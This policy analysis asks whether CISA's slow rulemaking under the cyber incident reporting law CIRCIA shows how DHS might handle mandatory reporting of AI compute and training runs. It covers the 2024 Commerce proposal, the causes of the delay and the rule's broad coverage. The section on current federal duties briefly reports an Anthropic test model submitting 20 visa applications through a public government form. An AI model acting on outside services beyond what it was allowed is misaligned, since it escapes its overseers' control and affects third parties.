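# CISA's cyber incident reporting rule as a template for Homeland Security oversight of AI

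## What the cyber reporting law requires and what AI compute reporting would require

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators of important services, such as electricity, fuel, water, hospitals and banking, to report serious cyberattacks against them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress passed the law more than four years ago, but no company has to report under it yet because CISA has not published the regulation that would put the requirement into effect.

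CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law, is relevant to AI policy because some members of Congress want DHS to have powers over advanced AI. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a July 2026 bill that would let the department order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. To use that power, DHS would need to know who is building such systems and with what hardware. One way to find out is to require developers to report the computing power they own and the large models they train. DHS has never run a reporting system like that, but it has spent four years building one for cyberattacks, and its record there is some indirect evidence of how it would handle reports on AI.

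### DHS, CISA and the reasons for the law

Congress created DHS in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, by merging agencies that dealt with borders, transport security, the coast and disaster relief. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency since 2018, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, the facilities and networks whose failure would endanger security, the economy or public health. It can give those operators few orders and, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, has historically relied on their voluntary cooperation.

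Reporting incidents to CISA is mostly voluntary outside federal civilian agencies, but some other organizations have to do it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, slightly overstated how voluntary it is by writing on 10 November that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report and that CISA encourages everyone else to do so. The draft regulation, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), lists narrower duties that already existed for certain pipeline, rail and aviation operators under Transportation Security Administration directives, for some grid operators under electricity reliability standards, and for cloud providers as a condition of federal authorization. Another body imposes each of these duties (for pipelines, rail and aviation, a sister agency within DHS),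 and CISA receives the reports.

Two attacks did much to persuade Congress that voluntary reporting was not enough. In 2020, Russian intelligence got into US agencies and companies through a doctored update to SolarWinds software. In May 2021, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a main fuel line to the East Coast for several days. Both added to a concern, as Nextgov put it, that voluntary reporting left the government blind to major incidents. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then raised fears of related attacks on American infrastructure. President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March.

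CISA counted more than three dozen federal cyber incident reporting rules in 2024, and every state has a data breach law. But most of the federal rules cover one industry or one type of organization, and nobody had the job of combining the information. A Senate committee complained in a December 2021 fact sheet that "no one U.S. Government agency has visibility into all cyber-attacks" on critical infrastructure.

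Congress wrote no explicit statement of purpose into CIRCIA, so CISA inferred one from the text and the legislative history. The agency is to track attackers' methods, find the weaknesses they exploit, warn other likely victims, help the current victim recover and support efforts to disrupt the attackers. Most of these uses require many reports. A single hospital's report is of limited value to anyone else, but fifty similar reports in a week reveal a campaign. When drafting the rule, CISA likewise concluded that it needed enough reports from across the infrastructure sectors, and it proposed to cover some 316,000 organizations.

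### The core duties

CIRCIA requires a covered entity (an organization the law requires to report) to report a covered cyber incident (one serious enough to trigger the duty) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. The entity must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If it later discovers substantial new or different information, it must supplement its earlier report.

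The 72-hour clock starts when an organization has good reason to think a reportable incident has occurred, even if the first signs appeared earlier. Suppose a technician at a water utility notices odd log entries on Monday, and by noon on Wednesday the security team has good reason to think that intruders have disabled part of the control system. The report is due by noon on Saturday. If the utility pays a ransom at noon on Thursday, it has to report the payment within 24 hours, by noon on Friday, which is a day before the report on the attack is due.

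Congress left most of the difficult definitions to CISA, including exactly which organizations and incidents are covered and what a report must contain. The deadlines don't apply to anyone until CISA settles these definitions in a regulation.

### How the statute becomes a binding rule

CIRCIA gave CISA two years, until 15 March 2024, to publish a draft regulation, and then 18 months from publication to issue the final one. CISA started in 2022 by asking for suggestions and holding listening sessions. On 4 April 2024 it published the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official daily journal, and invited anyone to comment, at first until 3 June. An agency has to consider the comments and answer the significant ones, and it may change the text in response. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores a serious objection.

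A rule of this importance then goes through White House regulatory review. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget, checks the agency's reasoning on costs and benefits, collects other departments' views, and can ask for changes or return the rule to the agency. Outsiders can make their case again at this stage, hence the title of the law firm Wiley Rein's notice to clients, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The CIRCIA rule reached the White House on 1 October 2026, about a year after its statutory deadline, and Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November. When the review ends, CISA can publish the final rule with an effective date.

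If Congress told DHS to collect reports on AI training and left the details to a regulation, DHS would presumably have to go through all of these stages, and developers would not have to report anything until it finished. Congress could shorten the process by writing the definitions into the statute. A president can sometimes shorten it too, by using a power granted by an existing law, and the one federal attempt at compute reporting began that way.

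### Compute, training runs and thresholds

The core of a modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer finds good values for them in a training run, in which thousands of chips in a data center process text, images or other data for weeks or months and adjust the weights a little at a time. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually measured in operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication.

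Regulators are interested in compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Developers can also estimate how much compute they will use before training starts, more confidently than anyone can predict what the finished model will be able to do. A compute threshold places a model, a developer or a cluster of machines under a rule once it passes a set amount of compute. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note on export controls by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls such a threshold a proxy for a model's capabilities.

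Compute is a rough proxy for a model's capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute, so each year stronger models fall below a fixed threshold. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies cross it. Any agency that relies on a compute threshold has to keep revising it.

If companies had to report training runs above a compute threshold, a government would learn which companies are about to train a very large model, when, and where the machines are. The number of operations wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous, but it would give the government a reason to ask further questions. The answers would probably provide most of the reporting scheme's value.

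### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal of 2024

The one detailed federal design for such reporting came from the Biden administration. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the task to the Secretary of Commerce rather than DHS. According to the Commerce Department's explanation in the Federal Register (2024), companies had to provide information if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of weights that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

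The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry to judge whether it can support the national defense. This allowed the government to start quickly. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs Commerce's export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the new duty three days later. So the federal government has collected mandatory reports on AI development at least once, and Commerce received them.

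The choice of statute also shaped the official reasons for collecting the information. The bureau argued that military suppliers would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know how many companies were making them, how reliable the models were, how well their makers protected them from hackers, and whether adversaries could use them to develop weapons. These questions concern industrial supply as much as safety. The act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security, but the president had delegated the relevant power to Commerce.

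On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed to turn the one-time survey into a standing duty. Two things would have triggered it:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), or planning one within six months;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal connections faster than 300 gigabits per second, or planning to.

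The order had set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the bureau planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

The proposal was aimed at clusters that could complete a reportable training run within weeks. A cluster that just met the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform the 10^26 operations that make a run reportable, if it ran at its theoretical maximum speed. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of that speed, so the run would take about a month. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip when the bureau drafted the rule.

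On 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would have emailed the bureau a notification of its reportable activities, including those planned for the following six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete submission and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

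The proposal required the bureau's questions to cover at least the company's current and planned training activities and the protections around them, who owned and held the weights and how the company secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous capabilities. The questions also had to cover other information on safety and reliability, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security." The proposal left the wording to the bureau, which could presumably have changed its questions from quarter to quarter without new rulemaking.

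The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the thresholds at the time and would have had to report. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. Both estimates are now two years old. According to the Federal Register notice, the training threshold was then above "all or virtually all models in use." The bureau expected the number of reporting companies to grow, though it could have limited that growth by raising the thresholds.

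President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, since a president cannot repeal a statute by order. A later administration could in principle conduct such a survey again, as long as Congress keeps the act's information-gathering powers in force. That is an inference from the legal basis the bureau cited, and no court has ruled on whether the act allows a permanent reporting duty for AI developers.

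### Activity reports and incident reports

A company owes an incident report because something has gone wrong. It owes an activity report because it is doing something, such as starting a training run, whether or not anything has gone wrong. CIRCIA demands incident reports. Compute reporting consists mainly of activity reports. ("Mainly", because the Commerce bureau's open-ended question about risks could also have brought incidents to light, if only on a quarterly schedule.)

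The distinction limits what CIRCIA can show about AI. CISA is building a system to take in urgent reports from a vast number of organizations, remove identities and send warnings to others within hours or days. A recipient of compute reports would hear from a handful of companies months ahead and would want each one identified. Reports from only 15 developers would be hard to keep anonymous anyway. So any trouble CISA has handling reports from hundreds of thousands of covered entities is weak evidence that it would have trouble with 15.

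Activity reports are also easier because a computing run of 10^26 operations is always deliberate, whereas a company may not know for months that hackers are in its network. Once it knows, it can still argue about when it "reasonably believed" so. A run of that size should also be harder to hide than a breach, because it needs buildings, electricity and chips that a government can observe by other means.

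AI compute reporting is harder in some respects than cyber incident reporting. Activity reports describe plans, which can change. A developer might also split its training into stages and argue that no single stage crosses the threshold. The Commerce proposal did little to settle that argument. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but gave no rule for adding the stages up. The reports' contents are also more valuable to competitors than most accounts of a cyberattack would be. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

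CISA has some experience with duties that depend on a threshold. For 16 years, it and its predecessors ran a program for high-risk chemical facilities, which CISA describes as those holding threshold quantities of certain chemicals. The program's duties applied because a facility held something dangerous, before any accident, so it resembles compute reporting more closely than CIRCIA does. Its legal authority expired in July 2023.

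### Federal reporting duties for AI developers today

As of mid-November 2026, no federal statute or regulation in force appears to require companies to report training runs or computing clusters.

The government has asked AI companies for incident reports. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that all AI companies must notify the government of such incidents and fix them. Its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). One of the task force's leaders, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to give early warning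 of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

Under CIRCIA, Congress has granted the power to demand reports, backed by subpoenas, but the rule that would put the reporting duty into effect is missing. The task force is in nearly the reverse position, because it has announced a reporting duty without pointing to a law that creates one. That may change. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that adopting the task force's charter started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which would end around 12 February 2027.

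Other federal measures either don't cover training runs or are voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House accord of 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments by six companies. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The framework for government review of advanced models before their release is also nominally voluntary, although Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, raised the question of whether it really is. Commerce still regulates AI hardware, but its newest rule, described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), concerns where American chips may go and does not require a developer training a model in Texas to report.

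There are many proposals for new duties. A June 2026 House bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026), which is closer to an activity report.

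## Why the final rule is late

Congress gave CISA about 42 months to turn CIRCIA into a binding rule, with 24 months to propose it and 18 more to finish it. By early December 2026, almost 57 months had passed, and CISA did not appear to have published the final rule. The proposal was 20 days late, and the final rule is now 14 months late.

That is a poor record, but some of the causes would have slowed any department, and Congress could avoid others by drafting the next law differently. Whether the delay is a reason to keep AI reporting away from DHS depends on how much each cause contributed.

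### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signs CIRCIA |
| 12 September 2022 | CISA publishes a request for information, open for 60 days, and announces listening sessions |
| 15 March 2024 | Deadline for the proposed rule |
| 4 April 2024 | CISA publishes the proposed rule |
| 3 July 2024 | Comment period ends, after a 30-day extension |
| 4 October 2025 | Deadline for the final rule |
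| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | DHS has no appropriations; CISA cannot hold the town halls planned for 9 March to 2 April |
| May 2026 | First replacement target for the final rule |
| 15–18 June 2026 | CISA holds the town halls |
| September 2026 | Second replacement target |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sends the final rule to the White House for review |

The early stages went roughly to plan. CISA received about 130 comments on its request for information, and about 730 people attended its listening sessions, according to the agency's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026). *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a 2024 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, counts the proposed rule among the first CIRCIA requirements that DHS met.

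The first sign of a delay came on 15 August 2025, seven weeks before the final deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026, taken from a regulatory agenda that had appeared only briefly on a White House website. The agenda was officially released on 4 September, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure* (2025). For a while it was unclear whether CISA would keep the 2024 proposal. Matishak's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reported that Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, promised news within weeks but would not say whether the agency would start a new rulemaking process.

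On 13 February 2026, CISA announced plans for seven online town halls. DHS ran out of money the next day. CISA set new dates in late May and held four sessions in June, which 1,200 people attended, according to CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA* (2026). A new agenda on 3 July set a September target. On 9 September Andersen, by then acting director, still called the rule "a work in progress", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026). The rule went to the White House three weeks later.

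### How much each cause explains

About eight of the 14 months of delay come from the decision, made by August 2025, to aim for May 2026 instead of October 2025. The lapse in DHS funding added two and a half months, and White House review has added two so far. CISA spent the remaining month and a half on further consultation and redrafting. These figures are approximate because the causes overlap, but whatever led to the 2025 decision seems to explain most of the delay.

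CISA attributed the delay to the public comments. A spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, told CyberScoop that many commenters wanted a narrower and less burdensome rule, better aligned with other agencies' requirements, and that CISA would use the extra time to look at ways of streamlining it (*CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026*, 2025). The comments were critical, but there were only about 300 of them, or one for every thousand organizations that the rule would cover. That is a modest number for a major federal rule, even allowing for trade associations that wrote on behalf of whole industries. CISA had also had the comments for more than a year when it announced the delay, and after the comment period closed it still listed 4 October 2025 as its target in the fall 2024 agenda. A decision by new leadership to give the objections more weight therefore explains the first delay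 better than the objections alone.

Lauren Boas Hayes, who ran the CIRCIA program from the law's signing until January 2025, blamed the change of administration. In CyberScoop's *CISA is facing a tight CIRCIA deadline* (2025), she wrote that the agency had always intended to meet the deadline but had said nothing about the rule since January. CISA had two months left to settle hundreds of policy questions, revise a 450-page regulation, coordinate the changes with other agencies and get White House approval. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration "burned seven months doing nothing".

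Neither is a neutral witness. Boas Hayes was defending her own program, and an October target in an agenda doesn't prove CISA would have met it. But the public record fits their account. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Stalls Compliance Plans for Cyber Breach Reporting Rule* (2026) described the February 2026 notice as the first substantial update since companies filed their comments in 2024. The new leadership also had reasons to slow down. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said in May 2025 that she would support reopening consultation with industry. President Trump had ordered agencies to cut regulatory burdens, which could delay the rule and narrow its scope, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

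A change of president can stall unfinished rules at any agency. Congress made this problem nearly unavoidable for CISA's rule, because its timetable put the final deadline eight and a half months into the next presidential term. CISA also had no Senate-confirmed director to make the policy decisions. The nominee, Sean Plankey, was still waiting for confirmation in March 2026, shortly after one acting director had replaced another.

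The CIRCIA rule survived the change of administration because a statute required it. The Commerce proposal for AI reporting, which was four months old at the time, was based on an executive order and did not survive.

Congress also contributed to the delay, though less directly, by leaving the main definitions to CISA. *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), the part of the U.S. Code that contains CIRCIA, lists factors for CISA to weigh, such as how likely hackers are to target an organization and how much harm a breach could do, but it includes no list of companies and no size limit.

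CISA drafted all of these definitions almost on time, so the workload can't have been the main obstacle. The rule was delayed because everything in it stayed open to revision. In February 2026, almost four years after the law passed, CISA was again asking the public whether company size should decide who reports, which incidents should count, what reports should contain and how its subpoenas should work. Any agency with a statute like this one would have faced the same pressure to revise its rule.

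CISA chose to hold the town halls. Federal rulemaking does not require them, as Byte Back's *CISA announces rescheduled virtual town hall meetings for CIRCIA rulemaking* (2026) pointed out, and CISA had written in the 2024 proposal that it planned no more public meetings, though it kept the option open. It changed its plan after many companies and trade groups asked to speak to it directly. The original plan gave each speaker three minutes, and CISA could not discuss its internal deliberations or promise changes. According to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, officials repeatedly asked critics for specific wording and objective criteria. This may produce a more workable rule, but CISA could have held these discussions in 2025, when Thompson complained that it had not begun any such process.

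The funding lapse is the easiest cause to measure. It lasted 76 days, furloughed about two-thirds of CISA's staff and halted most of the agency's regulatory work. The last town hall took place 77 days after its original date, so the lapse seems to explain almost all of that delay. CISA then took 105 days to send the rule to the White House. If it had finished the town halls on 2 April as planned and worked at the same speed, the rule would have reached the White House in mid-July, still more than nine months late.

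In July 2026 a CISA spokesperson blamed the delay on "multiple funding lapses". One of these, the 43-day government-wide shutdown in October and November 2025, began only three days before the statutory deadline, after CISA had already given up on meeting it.

The 2026 funding lapse is the clearest example of a cause specific to DHS. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the rest of the government had full-year funding, but DHS did not because of a standoff in Congress over immigration enforcement. An AI reporting office inside DHS would run the same risk of losing funding over a dispute unrelated to its work, while one inside Commerce would have stayed open that spring.

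White House review, by contrast, has so far been unremarkable. It can take up to 90 days, which here would run to 30 December, although *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted that many final rules have cleared it in a few weeks. It can't explain the missed deadline, because CISA submitted the rule 362 days late. The review probably took up some of CISA's attention beforehand. Two days before the submission, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

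All these delays were easier to accept because missing the deadline did CISA little harm. The statute sets no consequence for a late rule, and companies that disliked the proposal benefited from each month of delay. A court can order an agency that has unreasonably delayed to act, but someone with standing has to sue, and the companies with the most at stake were mostly asking for less regulation.

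Political pressure was weak too. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, supported the extension as long as CISA used it to listen to industry. In a report on the fiscal 2027 budget, House appropriators urged CISA to finish the rule promptly, but the deadline had passed months earlier. Federal law often sets deadlines without effective enforcement, and nothing about this one was specific to DHS.

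### The pipeline directive of 2021

DHS can act quickly on cybersecurity, as it did after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021. About three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that handles pipeline security as well as airport screening, issued a binding directive. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and check their systems for weaknesses. A second directive in July prescribed specific defenses.

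TSA could move this fast because of a power Congress gave it after the September 11 attacks, in section 114(l) of title 49 of the U.S. Code. When the head of TSA decides that a directive must be issued immediately to protect transportation security, TSA issues it without public notice or comment. A board of senior officials from several departments then reviews the directive, which lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it.

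The pipeline companies therefore had no right to see a draft, and TSA did not have to answer their objections before the order took effect. Some of the drawbacks showed up later. Operators complained that the second directive was too prescriptive, and in July 2022 TSA rewrote it to let them choose how to achieve the required results. TSA has also had to issue more than twenty directives for pipelines and railways since the first two.

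TSA turned to ordinary rulemaking to replace its directives with something permanent, and it has been as slow as CISA. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSA asked for early comments in 2022, published a proposal in November 2024 and had still not finished in June 2026. The agency imposed a reporting duty by directive in about three weeks but has not made it permanent in more than five years. The proposed TSA rule would cover only 293 operators, about a thousandth of the number in CISA's proposal, so regulating fewer organizations does not guarantee a faster rule.

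The Coast Guard, which is also part of DHS, proposed a cybersecurity rule in February 2024, six weeks before CISA proposed its own, and published the final version on 17 January 2025, less than 11 months later. Its task was easier because its rule added duties for ships and port facilities that already had to maintain security plans, whereas CISA had to define from scratch which organizations its rule would cover. The Coast Guard also finished three days before the change of administration, while CISA and TSA were still working on their rules a year and a half after it. Three cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the delay has more to do with legal authority and timing than with the department.

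### What the delay would mean for AI reporting

An industry representative told CyberScoop that when CIRCIA was set up, "we didn't even have the first generation of ChatGPT." Counting only whole version numbers, OpenAI has released three generations of models since the law passed: GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026. Anthropic had no public model when President Biden signed the law and is now on its fifth generation. Version numbers are a crude measure because companies choose their own, but any reasonable count would give at least three generations.

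Two of OpenAI's three model generations arrived before 4 October 2025, within the time Congress had allowed. An agency that met every CIRCIA deadline would have started work in the GPT-3 era and issued its rule in the GPT-5 era. For AI, the 42 months in the statute are arguably a bigger problem than the 14-month overrun. Definitions of hacking and ransom payments can hold up fairly well over such a delay, but a compute threshold chosen at the beginning would probably need revision before anyone had to comply with it.

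Any estimate of how long a DHS rule on AI reporting would take is an inference. Some parts would be easier than they were for CISA, which had to describe 16 infrastructure sectors. The central definition in a compute rule could be a single number, and Commerce expected at most 15 companies to be covered at first. But TSA's slow progress with 293 operators suggests that a short list of companies isn't enough to get a rule through a change of administration, and the largest AI developers can afford to contest every definition. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, sets a 90-day deadline for rulemaking, which is as long as CIRCIA's comment period alone.

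DHS also could not use TSA's shortcut, the power to issue emergency directives, to make a developer report a training run, because that power covers only transportation security. Congress could create a similar power for AI, and it would suit a sudden danger, such as the discovery that hackers had stolen a model's weights. It would suit routine reporting less well. Training runs happen all the time, and an agency that declared a standing emergency to collect quarterly reports would have trouble defending it in court.

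### Ways to draft around the delay

Congress could write reporting duties that are binding without an agency rule. The statute would specify who must report, what they must report and from what date, and the agency would only have to provide a place to send the reports. California did much of this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The legislature set the threshold in the text at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

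This would have been difficult for CIRCIA, because Congress would have had to define covered entities across the whole economy. It looks much more feasible for compute reporting, where a single threshold would largely determine who must report. The drawback is that Congress would have to pass another law to change a threshold that was badly chosen or had become outdated. In the meantime, companies would have to interpret any unclear wording without official guidance. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the agency adjust the threshold by regulation, with the statutory number in force until it does. A late rule would then do much less harm, because an old threshold would still apply instead of none.

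An interim final rule takes effect before the public comments on it. Agencies can issue one on their own if they have good cause to skip the usual steps, but courts read that exception narrowly, so an explicit instruction from Congress is safer. Congress gave DHS such an instruction in October 2006, with six months to issue interim final regulations for high-risk chemical facilities, and DHS published them in April 2007. It did not settle the list of chemicals and the quantities that would trigger the duties until November, after receiving comments on a draft. Under an interim final rule, companies have to spend money complying with a text that may change. They also have less influence over it, since an agency with a working rule has little reason to reopen it.

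Congress can also attach a consequence to the deadline. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, the government's proposed food label rules were to become final automatically if the Food and Drug Administration missed its deadline. With a clause like that in CIRCIA, the 2024 proposal would have become binding on 4 October 2025. Companies would have had to follow a draft that many considered far too broad and that CISA was reportedly planning to pare back. Such a clause also favors anyone who prefers the draft, because they only have to wait. An agency that expects to miss its deadline might also propose a timid rule.

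CISA could have shortened the process without help from Congress by starting with a narrow rule, such as one limited to the largest operators and the most serious attacks. The statute lets it amend the rule later, and one industry source told CyberScoop that CISA now seems inclined to begin with something smaller and build on it. But each expansion would need a new proposal and another round of comments, so organizations left out of the first version could stay out for years.

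## Which organizations must report

CISA started with a broad proposal that would cover 316,244 organizations, from national banks to small radio stations, and companies have argued ever since that it doesn't need reports from so many. Most of that argument wouldn't apply to an AI rule, which would cover far fewer companies, but there would probably still be disputes about exactly which ones must report.

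### The covered entity test

CIRCIA allows CISA to demand reports only from "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector" and lets the agency choose which ones. A 2013 presidential directive lists 16 such sectors, including energy, water, health care, financial services, information technology, and food and agriculture. The directive doesn't set the sectors' boundaries, so CISA took them from plans that government and industry had written together. Those plans define the sectors broadly. Food and agriculture includes about 2.1 million farms and more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service businesses, and the health sector includes cemeteries. CISA concluded that the vast majority of the roughly 35 million businesses and other organizations in the United States belong to at least one sector. Law firms, advertising firms, political parties and think tanks generally don't belong to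 any.

Almost anyone can pass that part of the test, so the rest of it does most of the work. An organization in one of the sectors becomes a covered entity if it meets either of these conditions:

- **Size criterion:** it is too large to count as a small business under the Small Business Administration's limit for its industry. In 2024 the limits ran from 100 to 1,500 employees in some industries and from $2.25 million to $47 million in annual revenue in others.
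- **Sector-based criteria:** it does something on CISA's list, such as running a large hospital, supplying IT to the federal government or providing communications services. Its size doesn't matter unless the criterion itself sets a minimum.

A national supermarket chain would have to report because of its size, and a radio station with five employees would have to report because it broadcasts to the public. CISA wrote no special criteria for the commercial facilities, dams, or food and agriculture sectors. It expected the size criterion, or the criteria for other sectors, to cover the important organizations in those three.

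The duty would apply to the whole organization. If a company owns 20 chemical distribution sites and only five are high-risk facilities under federal rules, it would have to report a serious attack on any of the 20. *CIRCIA Is Coming* (2026), a note from the law firm Fox Rothschild, warned government contractors that this could bring in many businesses that people don't normally associate with critical infrastructure.

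### Where the 316,244 come from

CISA's own estimates show which criteria produce the number. The shares below are percentages of the total before CISA adjusted for overlap.

| Criterion | Organizations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors and suppliers | 80,000 | 23% |
| Communications services | 71,250 | 20% |
| Financial services | 42,965 | 12% |
| Critical manufacturing | 42,728 | 12% |
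| Size criterion | 35,152 | 10% |
| Health care | 14,418 | 4% |
| Water and wastewater | 14,295 | 4% |
| Education | 13,421 | 4% |
| Information technology | 6,708 | 2% |
| Eight other criteria | 30,446 | 9% |
| **Total before overlap** | **351,383** | **100%** |

Defense and communications account for 43% of the total, and adding finance and manufacturing brings the share to two-thirds. Many organizations meet more than one criterion, such as a defense contractor that is also a manufacturer. CISA subtracted 10% for this overlap to get 316,244, but the 10% is an assumption, so the final figure is less exact than it looks.

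Although the rule has a size criterion for larger companies, about nine in ten of the organizations it would cover are small businesses that meet a sector-based criterion. Most small businesses still wouldn't have to report, since the rule would cover less than 1% of US organizations. But CISA estimated that another 13 million organizations would have to spend some time working out that they don't have to report.

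### Why CISA wanted broad coverage

Congress told CISA to base its definition on three factors: how much an attack on an organization could harm national security, the economy or public health; how likely attackers are to target it; and how much an attack on it would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA decided that it had to consider all three but that an organization didn't have to score highly on each. It gave the example of a company with sensitive intellectual property whose theft could damage national security without disrupting any infrastructure. CISA did not mention AI there, but the description would fit a developer that holds the weights of an advanced model.

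CISA chose to cover a broad range of organizations mainly because it needed many reports. It had more discretion over which organizations to cover than over which incidents they must report, because Congress had limited the kinds of incident. If CISA had also kept the list of organizations narrow, it would have received few reports.

CISA argued that the rule should cover large companies because they serve more people, run more of the country's infrastructure and attract more attacks. For the last point, it cited Verizon's annual studies of security incidents. Among incidents where Verizon knew the victim's size, organizations with more than 1,000 employees suffered 23.5% in one year's data and 41% in the next. Fewer than 1% of US businesses are that large.

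This evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of incidents at large organizations fell from 636 to 489. Their share rose only because the total fell faster, from 2,701 to 1,183. Large organizations are also better at noticing attacks, as CISA argued elsewhere in the proposal, so they will be overrepresented in any such data. They probably face more attacks than a typical small business, but these figures can't show how many more.

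### The objections and CISA's answers

Before CISA proposed the rule, companies and associations disagreed about which organizations it should cover. In written comments from late 2022, SolarWinds, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Computing Technology Industry Association recommended covering every organization with at least 50 employees, a lower threshold than CISA later chose. Others opposed any size test. The Information Technology-ISAC, through which IT companies share threat information, wanted CISA to consider how critical a company's products are to infrastructure. ISC2, an association of security professionals, and NCTA, which represents cable companies, made similar arguments.

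After CISA published the proposal, critics focused on its breadth. *Surveying CIRCIA* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) records a House subcommittee hearing on 1 May 2024 at which the senior Democrat, Eric Swalwell, predicted that the broad definitions would lead to overreporting. He compared the rule to Automated Indicator Sharing, an earlier CISA program for exchanging technical data about threats, which he said had too often put "quantity over quality." He also warned against burdening small and medium-sized businesses with reports that would be "worthless data to CISA." Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, spoke mainly about duplicate reporting rules in his opening statement.

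Speakers repeated these complaints at the June 2026 town halls. Fein and colleagues reported that numerous speakers wanted a narrower definition and that many wanted CISA to drop the size criterion. CISA officials made no commitment but asked how they could refine the sector-based criteria. Fein and colleagues took this as a sign that the agency might be considering technical clarifications.

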